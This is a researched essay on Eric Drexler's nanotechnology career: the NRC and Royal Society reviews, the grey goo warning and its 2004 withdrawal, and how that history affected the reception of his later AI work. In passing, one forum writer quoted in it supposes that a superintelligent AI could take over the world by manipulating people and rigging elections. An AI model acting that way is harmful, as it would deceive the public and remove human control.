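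The committee was more reserved about Drexler's own designs. A practical factory would have to work very fast, with very few errors and almost no wasted energy. Drexler had given technical arguments that this was attainable. The committee accepted that they used established science and named no flaw in them, but it had no experimental evidence for many of the key ideas. Showing by calculation that a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it", and the committee did not think the arguments yet amounted to a research plan. It reported that most scientists and engineers in the field thought it was too early to predict what such systems could eventually do.

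The committee placed this work outside the mainstream of both science, which seeks new knowledge, and engineering, which usually designs things people can build soon. But it also compared the work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of rockets, a precedent Drexler had already chosen for himself, and with proposals for a space elevator, which nobody has built. The two examples express the committee's position fairly well: visionary engineering of this kind sometimes succeeds, and nobody could tell from the calculations alone whether this case would.

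The committee asked for basic experimental steps and for "proof-of-principle" studies with some immediate value. It ended by saying that the most appropriate funding would depend on whether investigators could produce experiments that "link to abstract models and guide long-term vision".

### Drexler's account of the review

In *Molecular Manufacturing* (2010), a post on his blog, Drexler called the report the most credible study of the subject to date and read its ending as a call for research. He admitted that its tone was sceptical and that skimming it could leave a negative impression. He also complained that in three years he had seen no federal document that acknowledged its conclusions, but he corrected this in a note to the post. The NNI's advisory panel had quoted them in one document but, by his account, had edited the passage so that it seemed to be about self-assembly.

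Drexler went further in an interview that Beckstead (2014) summarised in *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014*. He said that leaders of the nanotechnology community in Washington were hostile to atomically precise manufacturing, and that there was pressure to prevent the study and, when that failed, pressure for a negative conclusion. He also said that the report recommended funding but that someone had removed the recommendation from the executive summary.

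Drexler was an interested party, and his claims are not equally well supported. Tinker's statement backs up his claim of an attempt to prevent the study. He named no person or incident to support his claim that the committee was pressured, and the committee did not reach a negative conclusion. Foresight Institute's *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing* reports that Drexler's co-author Chris Phoenix left the workshop expecting a fair hearing and "open-minded and very careful study". Phoenix had seen only the public part of the process, so private pressure remains possible.

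The charge about the summary is half right. In the summary, the National Research Council committee still called experiments "appropriate" for finding out what molecular manufacturing could do, but it left out the words about research funding. The summary has several paragraphs headed "Recommendation", on matters such as budget tracking and education, and none concerns molecular manufacturing. The sentence on funding has no such heading in the chapter either. An official who read only the summary would have learned that the feasibility of these systems was unproven and would have found nothing to act on. The omission could be the result of interference, or of an editor shortening a long report.

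### The Royal Society's dismissal

Britain's Royal Society had been much blunter in a 2004 report with the Royal Academy of Engineering. Its working group had "seen no evidence" in peer-reviewed journals that machines like Drexler's were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or in industry. Open Philanthropy found that only two pages of the report dealt with the subject, and that these were based on three sources, including the inconclusive Drexler–Smalley letters.

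These are weak reasons for a national academy's verdict. The lack of mainstream interest is especially weak evidence about feasibility if scientists were avoiding the subject to protect their reputations. The lack of published support was a better reason, since Drexler had made his fullest case in a book and no laboratory had built any such machine. The Society's conclusion probably harmed Drexler's standing more than the American review repaired it, because "no evidence" is easier to remember than four pages of qualified uncertainty.

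### Fear of association or hard science

Molecular manufacturing had no programme of its own, although neither official body had refuted it. Drexler blamed institutions, writing in 2010, "The science is ready. The institutions are not." Looking back, Marblestone thought many scientists had shunned the field because being linked with "speculation, dogmatism and alarm" could damage their careers. A 2004 remark by Thomas Theis, a physicist at IBM, suggests how this worked in practice. He said he wanted to help schoolteachers tell "the science fiction version" of Drexler's vision from what scientists were really doing (reprinted in Lovy, *QuoteBot*, 2004).

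Richard Jones, by contrast, told Open Philanthropy that he thought progress had been slow mainly because the science is so challenging, and he denied any concerted effort to limit funding. Much ordinary nanoscience bears directly on the proposals in *Nanosystems*, even when the researchers never mention Drexler. Eigler's work with single atoms, for example, had attracted interest and investment. Jones did acknowledge that ambitious and uncertain projects have trouble winning grants.

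Commercial worry about Drexler's image explains the change of wording much better than the difficulty of the science does. It also helps to explain why nobody in government took up a report that had left open the possibility of molecular manufacturing. Scientific difficulty cannot explain the events of 2003, because a feasibility study is cheap and could have shown whether the problem was too hard.

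However, politics in Washington is a poor explanation for why no one has built a nanofactory. Even with its original wording, the House bill would have funded a review, not laboratory work. Japan and the European Union were each spending about as much on nanoscale research as the United States, and no American lobby controlled their budgets. In Britain, Philip Moriarty won public money for mechanosynthesis but still had trouble working with diamond. Even Marblestone, who stressed the fear of association, said that the basic tools and knowledge did not exist by 2003. Drexler gave Beckstead some non-political reasons why the 2007 technology roadmap had little effect, including its diffuse recommendations and a lack of influential participants.

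Although Jones was a sceptic who blamed the difficulty of the science, his figures suggest that the choice of what to fund also mattered. He estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. That is $15 million a year, or about one per cent of the more than $1.5 billion that the 2015 federal budget provided for the NNI. The money would have paid for more experiments, but nobody knows whether they would have brought a nanofactory any closer.

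Judging by the record, powerful people probably excluded molecular manufacturing before anyone had tested the idea properly. Such treatment is unfair to the idea's proponent, but it isn't evidence that the machines would work.

### The sabotage story

A simpler version of this story later reached AI discussion forums through a review of *Where Is My Flying Car?*, a book by J. Storrs Hall that blames public funding for holding back technology. According to the review, the Clinton administration put $500 million into nanotechnology in 1990, which set off an academic civil war. In this account, materials scientists renamed their own work "nanotech", ruined the reputation of real nanotechnology to secure the grants, and took all the money. One forum user who repeated the passage wondered whether similar sabotage could stop AI research, but was not sure that sabotage had ended nanotechnology.

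The date is wrong by a decade. Bill Clinton took office in 1993, and the NNI dates from 2000. The sum is close to the first annual request of $464 million, but this was one year's spending across several agencies, which kept rising, and not a single award that one discipline could win.

The account of motives is partly right. Researchers did adopt the "nano" label once it attracted money, but they could do that without plotting against Drexler, and the account leaves out the business lobby responsible for the best-documented act of exclusion. A fight over NNI money cannot have started the hostility, because *Scientific American* published its critical article on Drexler's programme in 1996, before the NNI existed. Materials scientists also did not get all the funding. In his 2010 post, Drexler described rapid progress in building with DNA and designed proteins, the route he now favoured,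 and said that programmes in biology and medicine had paid for most of it.

The forum post *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* agrees that Hall describes the mainstream reaction fairly well, but says this is "not the whole story" and asks why the military did not fund the technology. The question is fair, because the armed forces had their own nanotechnology programme and little reason to care whether Drexler's ideas embarrassed companies that made products such as sunscreen.

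## Drexler's withdrawal of the grey goo warning

The grey goo scenario that worried Senator Allen and the NanoBusiness Alliance came from a short passage in *Engines of Creation*. In June 2004 Drexler publicly called the scenario a distraction. By then Congress had already dropped its study of molecular manufacturing.

### The warning of 1986

In the passage, part of which Open Philanthropy reprints, Drexler noted that the first transistor computers soon beat the best vacuum-tube computers because transistors were better devices. He reasoned that early replicators built by assemblers could beat the most advanced organisms in the same way. He imagined artificial plants, with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day, that would crowd out real plants and fill the land with foliage nothing could eat. Artificial bacteria that could eat almost anything might spread like pollen and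 reduce the living world to dust in days. He wrote that the replicators need not be grey or gooey, and that the name emphasized that something able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than crabgrass.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler concluded that humanity "cannot afford certain kinds of accidents" with replicating assemblers. He wrote that such replicators could be too tough, small and fast to stop, at least if no one prepared for them, and he went on to propose safeguards. Later retellings often left out the condition about preparation.

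The comparison with transistors covers only part of what an organism does. A plant with better leaves still has to gather materials, process them and build its offspring without help. The passage doesn't explain how one tiny machine would do all this, and the later case against an accident rests largely on how hard that would be.

### From the book to the front pages

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s. It reassured him that abundance was on its way, so he saw less reason to stay up all night solving present problems. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 one of them, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that electronic devices made from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread the book and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section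 on dangers.

The result was Joy's (2000) essay in *Wired*, *Why the future doesn't need us*. It grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off only once, a self-copying robot can become many. Joy quoted Drexler's passage at length, added that grey goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident", and called some of the proposed safeguards naive. He thought the breakthrough needed for assemblers would quite likely come within 20 years.

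The news about molecular circuits that had changed Joy's mind gave little support to that forecast, because such circuits do not build anything. But his essay brought the scenario to a new audience and presented it alongside a fear about AI. Joy expected computers to be powerful enough by about 2030 to make an intelligent robot possible, and he thought robots that made improved copies of themselves were only a small step beyond that.

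Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* is also about machines that reproduce. He told Publishers Weekly (2002) that it started with Frankenstein and the question of what a monster loose in the twenty-first century would look like. In the novel, the monster is a swarm that escapes from a laboratory in the Nevada desert and evolves as it hunts.

Chris Phoenix, who later wrote the 2004 paper with Drexler, reviewed the novel for Nanotechnology Now in January 2003. He pointed out that Crichton's robots do not copy themselves directly, because separate assemblers build them from chemicals made by bacteria. He accepted that real grey goo was possible but thought it would be far more complex than a car, and probably more complex than the Space Shuttle. In his view, a failing company could not produce it in a few weeks by altering another product, as one does in the book.

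The phrase was in British headlines by March 2003, when Phillips (2003) asked in *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* whether scare stories would stifle nanotechnology at birth. The Prince of Wales, now King Charles III, then expressed concern about the technology. ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* describes tabloid headlines about grey goo on front pages around the world. In *Small cause for concern*, published in *The Spectator*, the science journalist Highfield (2003) wrote that the Prince's "great worry" was swarms of nanomachines turning everything in their path to goo.

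In an article that Times Higher Education's *Renewed calls for assessment of nanotechnology risks* (2004) dates to 11 July 2004, the Prince of Wales wrote that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe that self-replicating robots would devour the planet. That month ETC Group (2004), which had campaigned for a moratorium on nanotechnology, dismissed grey goo as a red herring. It was more worried about "green goo", its name for the dangers of combining living organisms with nanoscale engineering. Although the headlines are good evidence that the phrase was famous, they don't reliably show that the Prince, nanotechnology's best-known British critic, believed in the scenario.

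### The paper by Phoenix and Drexler

*Safe Exponential Manufacturing* appeared in 2004 in *Nanotechnology*, a journal of the Institute of Physics. Phoenix was then research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group concerned with the effects of molecular manufacturing.

"Exponential" refers to production that increases the capacity for further production. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*, Phoenix later gave the example of a factory that copied itself in a day, which could yield about a billion factories after thirty daily doublings. Smalley had used similar arithmetic in 2001 to argue that useful production would need self-copying assemblers. Phoenix and Drexler argued that fixed factories could grow in number just as dramatically without free-living replicators.

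Drexler estimated how quickly a factory could make the parts for another in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*. If molecules one nanometre apart move past a device at ten centimetres a second, the device can perform 100 million reactions a second. Drexler divided that by 100 to allow for everything else a factory has to do. At the lower rate, a factory about a metre across could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes. It would need suitable chemicals, energy and cooling throughout, and would stop if any of these ran out.

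Grey goo would have to be self-sufficient. As Phoenix explained to GiveWell, someone would have to shrink both the nanofactory and the equipment that processes its raw materials, and make them mobile. Each machine would need a small, efficient computer and a way to gather its own raw materials, and it would have to be too small to clean up easily. A faulty nanofactory might spoil its product or break down, but it could not acquire all these abilities by accident.

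The paper also argued that manufacturers have no economic reason to take on the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require, since fixed factories are more efficient. This argument works well for accidents but less well for deliberate misuse, because an attacker may want a runaway replicator. Joy had already pointed out that the user of such a weapon need not be suicidal, since a designer could limit it to one region or group of people.

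*Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, an essay that cites both Phoenix and Drexler, makes a similar objection. It accepts that safeguards could prevent the accidental creation of self-replicating devices but denies that this removes the threat. It describes an attack in which the devices spread through living matter before they begin destroying it. The destruction could be very fast because it would not have to spread outward from a single point. The essay concludes that the world would need a nanotechnological "immune system" that could detect dangerous replication even at very low concentrations. This limits the 2004 argument, though Phoenix and Drexler had themselves asked for more attention to deliberate misuse.

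### What Drexler withdrew

In the Institute of Physics's announcement of the paper, Drexler said that runaway replicators were possible in theory but that nobody could build them with the tools of the day. The announcement's title, "Nanotechnology Pioneer Slays Grey Goo Myths", could have led anyone who read only the title to conclude that he now thought them impossible.

Drexler (2004) explained himself more fully on 18 June in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. He called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" but repeated that physical law does not forbid runaway replication. He also stood by his decision to discuss the risks in his 1986 book. He had feared that people would be so taken with benefits such as cures for cancer that they would ignore the dangers. Joy's first reading of the book suggests that this fear was reasonable.

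Drexler no longer treated accidental grey goo as a leading concern. He now wrote that the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technologies amid economic and strategic competition. Part of this change was one of emphasis, since in 1986 he had said that certain accidents could not be allowed to happen but had not quite called them the main danger. The change in the proposed machine, from free-moving replicators to fixed factories, mattered more, because no manufacturer would then have to handle something that might get loose.

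Drexler wished he had described desktop factories sooner, so that people would have pictured a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet. He also wished he had chosen a less catchy name than "grey goo", and suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. That name describes an attack, though, whereas the 1986 passage warned about accidents.

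Newspapers had trouble reporting this position. Drexler complained that the *Sydney Morning Herald* had him saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and then, two sentences later, warning that powerful non-replicating weapons were a far more serious danger. The correction did not end the political worry either. Senator Allen was still talking about public fear of grey goo eight months later.

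### Ten years on

Both men kept to this position. In August 2014 Phoenix told GiveWell that grey goo was not the main threat and would serve no practical purpose, though he thought someone would probably try to make it eventually. He worried more about weapons that factories could produce in rapidly growing numbers, such as mosquito-like machines carrying a deadly substance. A country might pre-emptively attack a rival that it expected to get such factories first.

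Drexler went further in a January 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy. According to notes of the conversation, he saw no risk of large-scale unintended physical consequences, because the technology was essentially small-scale chemistry and mechanical devices. He held that grey goo had "nothing to do with" factory-style machinery, and that anyone who wanted a dangerous product would have to make it intentionally. As a safeguard, he proposed a factory that could make only a narrow range of products.

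These notes are good evidence of what the two men believed, but not of whether they were right. Nick Beckstead, who took part in both interviews, had worked with Drexler at Oxford, and the notes mainly list each man's points. Open Philanthropy remained highly uncertain about whether grey goo was feasible, how much molecular manufacturing would help someone make it, and whether anyone would want to. Richard Jones and Adam Marblestone, neither of whom had written the 2004 paper, also thought such a catastrophe was distant and perhaps unlikely.

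### Retreat or correction

The withdrawal can be read as a retreat that showed the first alarm to have been careless. Drexler had described a vivid catastrophe in a popular book without working out what the machine would need, and he took 18 years to correct it publicly. By his own account, researchers had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than a decade before 2004, so he had good reason to correct the popular picture well before Joy and Crichton spread it. Smalley had accused him of frightening children shortly before the correction, which made it easy to suspect that he was giving way to pressure.

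The withdrawal can also be read as a correction by someone willing to revise his views. The engineering reasons for abandoning free-moving replicators came before the public quarrel, so Smalley cannot have prompted them. Drexler also kept views that were still awkward for him. He continued to say that runaway replicators were possible and that people might misuse molecular manufacturing in other ways, though the nanotechnology business would have much preferred him to say that such replicators were impossible.

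The record supports the more generous account of why Drexler changed his mind, but also the harsher criticism of how long he took to tell the public. He mostly regretted the name and the image, though the analysis would still have been missing under a less catchy name.

A reader who thinks the 1986 warning was careless may doubt Drexler's judgement about other distant technologies, while one who sees the withdrawal as an honest correction may trust him more. Like the 2004 paper, his later AI work gives less prominence to a runaway agent and more to what people do with capable tools, but that similarity alone does not show that the withdrawal affected anyone's opinion of that work. In 2015, four years before he published his main AI report, Open Philanthropy described his position on grey goo without counting it for or against his judgement. It is unclear whether any reader of the report has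 thought less or more of him because of the withdrawal.

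## The view that the history made the AI work suspect

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk with the same title as the report that followed, Drexler (2018) said that for years people could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI. "Now it's the other way around," he told the audience at EA Global, an effective altruism conference in London. He described the change as a shift in the Overton window, the range of ideas people can voice without seeming foolish.

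Drexler's interest in AI began long before nanotechnology seemed a lost cause, which counts against the view that he took up AI for that reason. In the talk he recalled discussing AI safety with Marvin Minsky around 1990. Minsky told him to write the ideas up, and Drexler called the delay "decades of procrastination". He had also written about AI in *Engines of Creation*, and he continued to work on nanotechnology after 2018. The change of climate may have affected which of these two old interests he pursued in public. He didn't say what caused the change, and the success of machine learning could explain why people now discussed advanced AI, regardless of what had happened to nanotechnology.

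Still, the remark shows that Drexler believed nanotechnology carried a stigma, and some of it could have affected how people received his work on AI. Readers could not check most of the 2019 report against working systems, so it was sensible to ask how Drexler's earlier account of an unbuilt technology had turned out. Nobody had built an assembler, a Nobel laureate had called it impossible, and Drexler had withdrawn his own best-known warning about it. If scientists avoided this kind of nanotechnology to protect their careers, as Adam Marblestone believed, they had reason to avoid its most famous advocate on any subject. A reader could also have distrusted the report because of a general suspicion of futurists or long-range forecasts, rather than of Drexler in particular.

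### Guilt by association

In 2009, ten years before the report, Dale Carrico, a critic of futurism, told a reader of his blog that Ray Kurzweil, Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec were "quite simply not taken seriously" outside their own circle. In the same post, *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy*, he was ruder about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who argues that superhuman machines would probably destroy humanity. Carrico was a polemicist, so his post is poor evidence of what scientists thought, but it shows that at least one critic was already dismissing nanotechnology and AI together. His dismissal of AI need not have depended on nanotechnology, since Moravec and Yudkowsky were known for their ideas about intelligent machines.

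Carrico had some reason to group them together. Richard Jones, the physicist who had doubted Drexler's machines but also rejected Smalley's reasoning, spoke at a Foresight meeting in San Francisco in 2005. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, he recalls that most people there expected Drexler's nanotechnology to bring material abundance and end disease and old age. They also expected humanity to merge with intelligent machines or be surpassed by them. Jones had a cordial reception but felt uncomfortable in "a large congregation whose belief system I didn't share". To a visitor like him, nanotechnology and superhuman AI belonged to the same belief system, so doubts about one could easily lead to doubts about the other.

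*For FAI*, a forum post from about 2013, is more direct evidence. ("FAI" stands for friendly AI, meaning AI that is safe for humanity.) The writer had some background in materials science and took the danger from AI seriously, but disliked how often discussions of it brought in molecular nanotechnology, for example as the means by which a superintelligent machine would take over the world. Such passages set off "every crackpot alarm I have" and made the writer nervous about showing the literature to colleagues. The writer thought that people who encountered the step from smart computers to nanobots too early might dismiss the whole movement as science fiction, and that the step was unnecessary because a clever machine could gain power by manipulating people and rigging elections.

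So nanotechnology could make a technically trained reader distrust writing about AI. But the writer was complaining about other people's scenarios, years before Drexler published his report, and considered human-level AI much more plausible than nanobots. The writer posted to ask for arguments about AI that did not depend on nanotechnology, and Drexler made one in his 2018 talk.

In one reply, a commenter complained that nobody wanted to hold Drexler accountable for the "grandiose, irresponsible" things he had written in the 1980s, and suspected him of trying to restore his reputation with a new book. This commenter counted old claims against new work, as the view predicts. Another commenter cited *Nanosystems* to defend Drexler's designs as physically possible, so even on one forum page his history affected readers differently.

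In a later forum discussion, a participant who had lived through both periods said Yudkowsky had come to hold a place in the culture similar to the one Drexler had held. In the participant's view, both described a future that depended on one technology and could end in catastrophe, and both supported it with technical arguments, Drexler's from physics and Yudkowsky's from computer science. The participant noted that people who distrust both utopias and dystopias say nanotechnology faded because something about it was never possible, and expect Yudkowsky's AI futurism to fade too. The participant disagreed and found both men's arguments logical.

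The comparison explains how a failure in one field could discredit work in another, but the distrust it describes passes from Drexler's nanotechnology to Yudkowsky's work on AI, not Drexler's. Drexler's work on AI disputes much of what Yudkowsky says about powerful agents taking over. Readers who reject both men as the same type of prophet will miss this disagreement, and some apparently have. In another forum thread, a participant thought it unfair to equate Drexler's views on AI with Yudkowsky's, and pointed out that much of the 2019 report argues against claims by Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

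### The Brundage notes

Some scholars of new technologies drew a more general lesson from Drexler's career. On 4 April 2014 Nick Beckstead, then a research fellow at FHI, spoke to Miles Brundage, a doctoral student at Arizona State University. Brundage worked in responsible innovation, which studies how to build social and ethical concerns into research as it happens. He had also read most of FHI's work on AI and attended a workshop there.

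According to Beckstead's notes, *A conversation with Miles Brundage* (2014), many people in the field knew about Drexler's nanotechnology and his debates with Smalley, and saw the episode as "a cautionary tale" against focusing on technology in the distant future. Those who worked on the governance of nanotechnology paid little attention to molecular manufacturing and studied nearer problems, such as nanoparticles. Brundage was in a good position to know, because his adviser, David Guston, directed a centre for nanotechnology and society at Arizona State, one of two centres that resulted from the US nanotechnology legislation.

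Beckstead also asked what these scholars thought of FHI. Brundage guessed that most had never heard of it, or else lumped it with futures studies, forecasting and "visioneering", a term the historian Patrick McCray had applied to Drexler and others. FHI often looked 20 or more years ahead. Brundage's colleagues thought that such predictions had generally failed, and that it was more useful to build institutions that could cope with many plausible futures than to know which one would arrive.

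These notes are the best evidence for the view that Drexler's history hurt him. They describe a group of professional readers who already cited his nanotechnology work as a warning and were inclined to put FHI in the same category. If an FHI report on superintelligence by Drexler had reached them, they would have had two reasons to put it aside, his history and its connection to FHI.

But Brundage did not connect the cautionary tale with AI. He attributed his colleagues' lack of interest in existential risk from AI to social scientists' usual habit of treating apocalyptic visions as something to explain, not as serious risks. He suggested that this habit came from ignorance of FHI's claims and from the long history of failed forecasts and recurring fears. Such distrust would have applied equally to Bostrom, who had never proposed an assembler, and it might have been just as strong if Drexler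 had never written about nanotechnology.

The notes also record the impression of one student, Brundage, who said his answer about FHI was speculation and that he did not know all the overlapping disciplines well. He was speaking five years before the report came out, so the people he described could not have been reacting to it. He added that the field had not been very successful at changing policy in the United States, which limits how much its distrust could have harmed Drexler there.

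Despite the lesson, the field soon turned to AI. Brundage (2019) wrote his dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, under Guston, and argued in it that understanding of how to govern AI had fallen behind technical progress.

### Nordmann's critique of speculative ethics

Brundage referred Beckstead to *If and Then*, a paper by Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Nordmann (2007) objected to arguments that start with a mere possibility and end with a demand for action. One example is the statement that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounted to murder. Nordmann accepted this conditional, but argued that people then drop the "if", although nobody has shown that the technology is coming, and anyone who doubts that research will bring immortality within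 a relevant time is treated as an accomplice to murder.

Nordmann also cited the claim that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare now for global abundance. He attributed it to Chris Phoenix's group, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Another of his examples was the claim that if machines gain more agency, we must change criminal law to hold them responsible. He did not mention Drexler by name, but he was already treating nanotechnology and AI as examples of the same mistake.

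He considered ethical concern a scarce resource, and complained that people who worried about machines reading thoughts were overlooking deep-brain stimulation. Doctors were already using it, and it can change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. He also distinguished what is physically possible, meaning that it breaks no law of nature, from what is technically possible, meaning that humans can build it. Promoters of nanotechnology, he wrote, often assume that whatever is physically possible is also technically possible.

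A reader deciding whether to prepare for a nanofactory needs to know whether anyone can make one, and exploratory engineering does not settle that. Nordmann's objection is therefore a fair criticism of readers who treat an exploratory engineering argument as a forecast, but it is less fair as a criticism of the argument itself.

Nordmann also criticised Bostrom on AI. In 2006 Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that it was therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann took him to be inferring from uncertainty that the two outcomes were equally likely, and compared this to creationists' demands that biologists supply absolute proof of evolution. But Bostrom was asking people to consider a possibility, and they can do that without giving it even odds, as they do when they insure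 their houses against fire. Nordmann's example is also weaker now, because AI does a good deal of expert work and far fewer people would call human-level AI by 2050 incredible.

Nordmann still had a point about priorities. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe, and the fact that no one can rule it out doesn't determine how much of people's limited attention it deserves. He noted that with global warming, people first looked for evidence that the trend was real and then discussed what to do about it.

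He also accepted reasonable extrapolation, and suggested that one way to recognise it is to check whether anyone is currently funding research based on the scenario. By this test Drexler's AI work does much better than his nanotechnology. Drexler began the 2018 talk by describing how developers were already producing systems that perform particular tasks and had begun to automate parts of their own work. He gave the example of software that could design neural networks better than human designers. A senior person at DeepMind had told him that choosing the settings for training a network would need human judgement, but DeepMind then published a paper in which an automated method did this better than people.

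No one could have checked an assembler in that way. Drexler's AI work resembles his nanotechnology work more closely in its most far-reaching prediction, that AI services would cover practically every human task at a superintelligent level. Nobody had built that in 2018 either, so someone who had learned from nanotechnology to distrust long chains of plausible steps had a reason to hesitate.

Nordmann's critique reached scientists. In *Against nanoethics*, Jones described meeting him at a discussion of the ethics of human enhancement, where Nordmann began by saying he was not really in favour of studying it. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009), a commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*, again warned against letting the ethics of nanotechnology become speculative. At least one reader saw a connection with AI, writing in a social media post that Nordmann's critique "reads a lot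 like anti-AI safety claims" and finding that annoying. The post was collected by Altmetric, which tracks mentions of academic papers.

But his position was never the consensus. Brundage mentioned that people in these fields disagreed about how far ahead to think. Nordmann later questioned the field's own reliance on anticipation in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*. More recently, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* has argued that reacting to AI is not enough. It defends looking ahead as far as present knowledge allows, and asks whether transformative AI is within that range.

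### Recent critics of AI futurism

If Drexler's past had made his AI work suspect, critics of AI futurism would probably cite it, since a celebrated prediction that went wrong helps their case. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the astrophysicist Adam Becker attacks the hope that AI will free humans from their biological limits and let them build an ever-growing society in space. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* sums up his view of that vision as "implausible and morally fraught".

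Jones's essay about the 2005 meeting, a review of Becker's book, explicitly links the two subjects. He says the communities that formed around the idea of a technological singularity fell into the pattern Nordmann had identified, in which speculation about extreme futures draws attention away from present problems. He reports "close to zero progress" towards Drexler's version of nanotechnology. But he also thinks the American scientific establishment treated Drexler unfairly, and calls him "interestingly wrong".

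Jones does not mention Drexler's work on AI, although he had followed Drexler for two decades and was writing about superintelligence. He discusses Drexler mainly for his nanotechnology and briefly mentions his early association with plans for space colonies. This suggests that Drexler's earlier career can lead a well-informed critic to overlook his later work without making the critic hostile to it.

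Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make a different charge in a 2024 paper. They argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven linked movements, from transhumanism to longtermism. A digest of the paper by Globaia lists Bostrom, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky among the leading figures, and FHI among the organisations. The digest does not list Drexler, though the paper may mention him. A reader persuaded by Gebru and Torres might distrust the 2019 report because FHI published it, a reason unrelated to nanotechnology.

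Gebru and Torres partly agree with Drexler on safety. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications but cannot properly test something as undefined as "AGI". Drexler also prefers to think about systems that do a definite task with limited time and resources. Gebru and Torres would presumably object to his expectation that such systems will together become superintelligent, but they could have cited him to support their point about testing.

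Other critics also make their case without mentioning Drexler. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) traces the belief that AGI is near to the singularitarian movement, which expected machine intelligence to transform history. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes talk of existential risk as "wishful worries" that distract from current harms, and names Bostrom, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Nordmann made much the same complaint about nanotechnology, but it is now aimed at people with more influence over AI than Drexler has. Critics may not mention his report because they dismissed him long ago or because they have never come across it, and their silence does not show which.

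## The view that the history gave Drexler authority

Admirers can read the same history in Drexler's favour. He warned about dangerous AI in 1986, discussed AI safety with Marvin Minsky around 1990, and co-founded the Foresight Institute long before most of today's AI safety organisations existed. After forty years of thinking about the subject, he may deserve a hearing that a newcomer would have to earn. The fight over nanotechnology can even count as a qualification, because it shows he will defend an unpopular position.

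Put this way, the claim is that people with limited time should read Drexler before most other writers on AI. A reader could agree and still think he is wrong. To argue that his history makes his conclusions more likely to be true, an admirer would have to show that his early judgements were correct.

### Thinking machines in *Engines of Creation*

Drexler did warn about AI early. He gave it a chapter in *Engines of Creation*, where he wrote that thinking machines "need not resemble human beings in shape, purpose, or mental skills". He distinguished technical AI, which would deal with the physical world and automate engineering and science, from social AI, which would deal with human minds and might pass for a person in conversation. A technical system could be a superb designer without anything like a personality. His 2019 Comprehensive AI Services model develops a similar idea, that capable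 systems can perform tasks without being agents.

Drexler's main example of a design program was EURISKO, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It had designed unusual fleets that helped Lenat win a science-fiction war game tournament, though Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit. Drexler expected later systems to be far faster. He estimated that a brain-like computer built by assemblers could think a million times as fast as a person, so it could do a year's work, at eight hours a day, in about ten seconds.

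In the chapter that contains the grey goo passage, Drexler named thinking machines alongside replicating assemblers as basic threats to life on Earth. He wrote that unless people learned to live with them safely, "our future will likely be both exciting and short". He also worried that a state with both technologies could discard its population. Most states need their people as workers, but a state with assemblers would not need anyone to make things, and advanced AI could replace its engineers, administrators and even leaders.

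Drexler still had this worry in 2018. When asked at his London talk whether large technology companies could be trusted to align AI with human goals, he said he was more concerned with "whether the organizations themselves are aligned with general goals". The record of his interest in AI and its misuse therefore spans more than thirty years.

However, the statistician I. J. Good had written about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would design better machines, and had raised the problem of keeping it under control, in 1965, two decades before Drexler's book. The 1986 book is good evidence that Drexler saw early which questions would matter, but it was a poor guide to how AI would arrive. EURISKO worked by hand-written rules, whereas the systems that later succeeded learn from data and run on ordinary chips made without assemblers.

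### Minsky and the Foresight Institute

In his foreword to *Engines of Creation*, Minsky praised Drexler's conduct as well as his ideas. He wrote that Drexler had for years presented his ideas to hardened sceptics and wishful dreamers, listened carefully to both, and sometimes changed his views. Few people could have given a better reference on AI in 1986. But Minsky's own forecasts were unreliable. In 1967 he had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

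The evidence for their conversations about AI safety is Drexler's recollection in the 2018 talk. Because he put off writing the ideas up, nobody can compare what he thought in 1990 with what he published in 2019. He also gave a reason not to overvalue an early start. In the past, he said, nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so people modeled it on themselves and imagined a rational agent pursuing goals. Researchers can now look at real systems. If he is right, much of the best evidence about AI is recent, and newcomers can study it as easily as he can.

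The Foresight Institute brought Drexler an audience that would later matter for AI. According to MIT Technology Review, its first meeting, in October 1989, attracted about 150 people, and more than half the talks dealt with policy, the theory of computation, the social consequences of nanotechnology or Drexler's assemblers. The magazine also reported that his vision had inspired dedicated followers among computer scientists. Chemists were best placed to find fault with an assembler, so a computer scientist could admire Drexler without having to settle the argument about reactive molecules.

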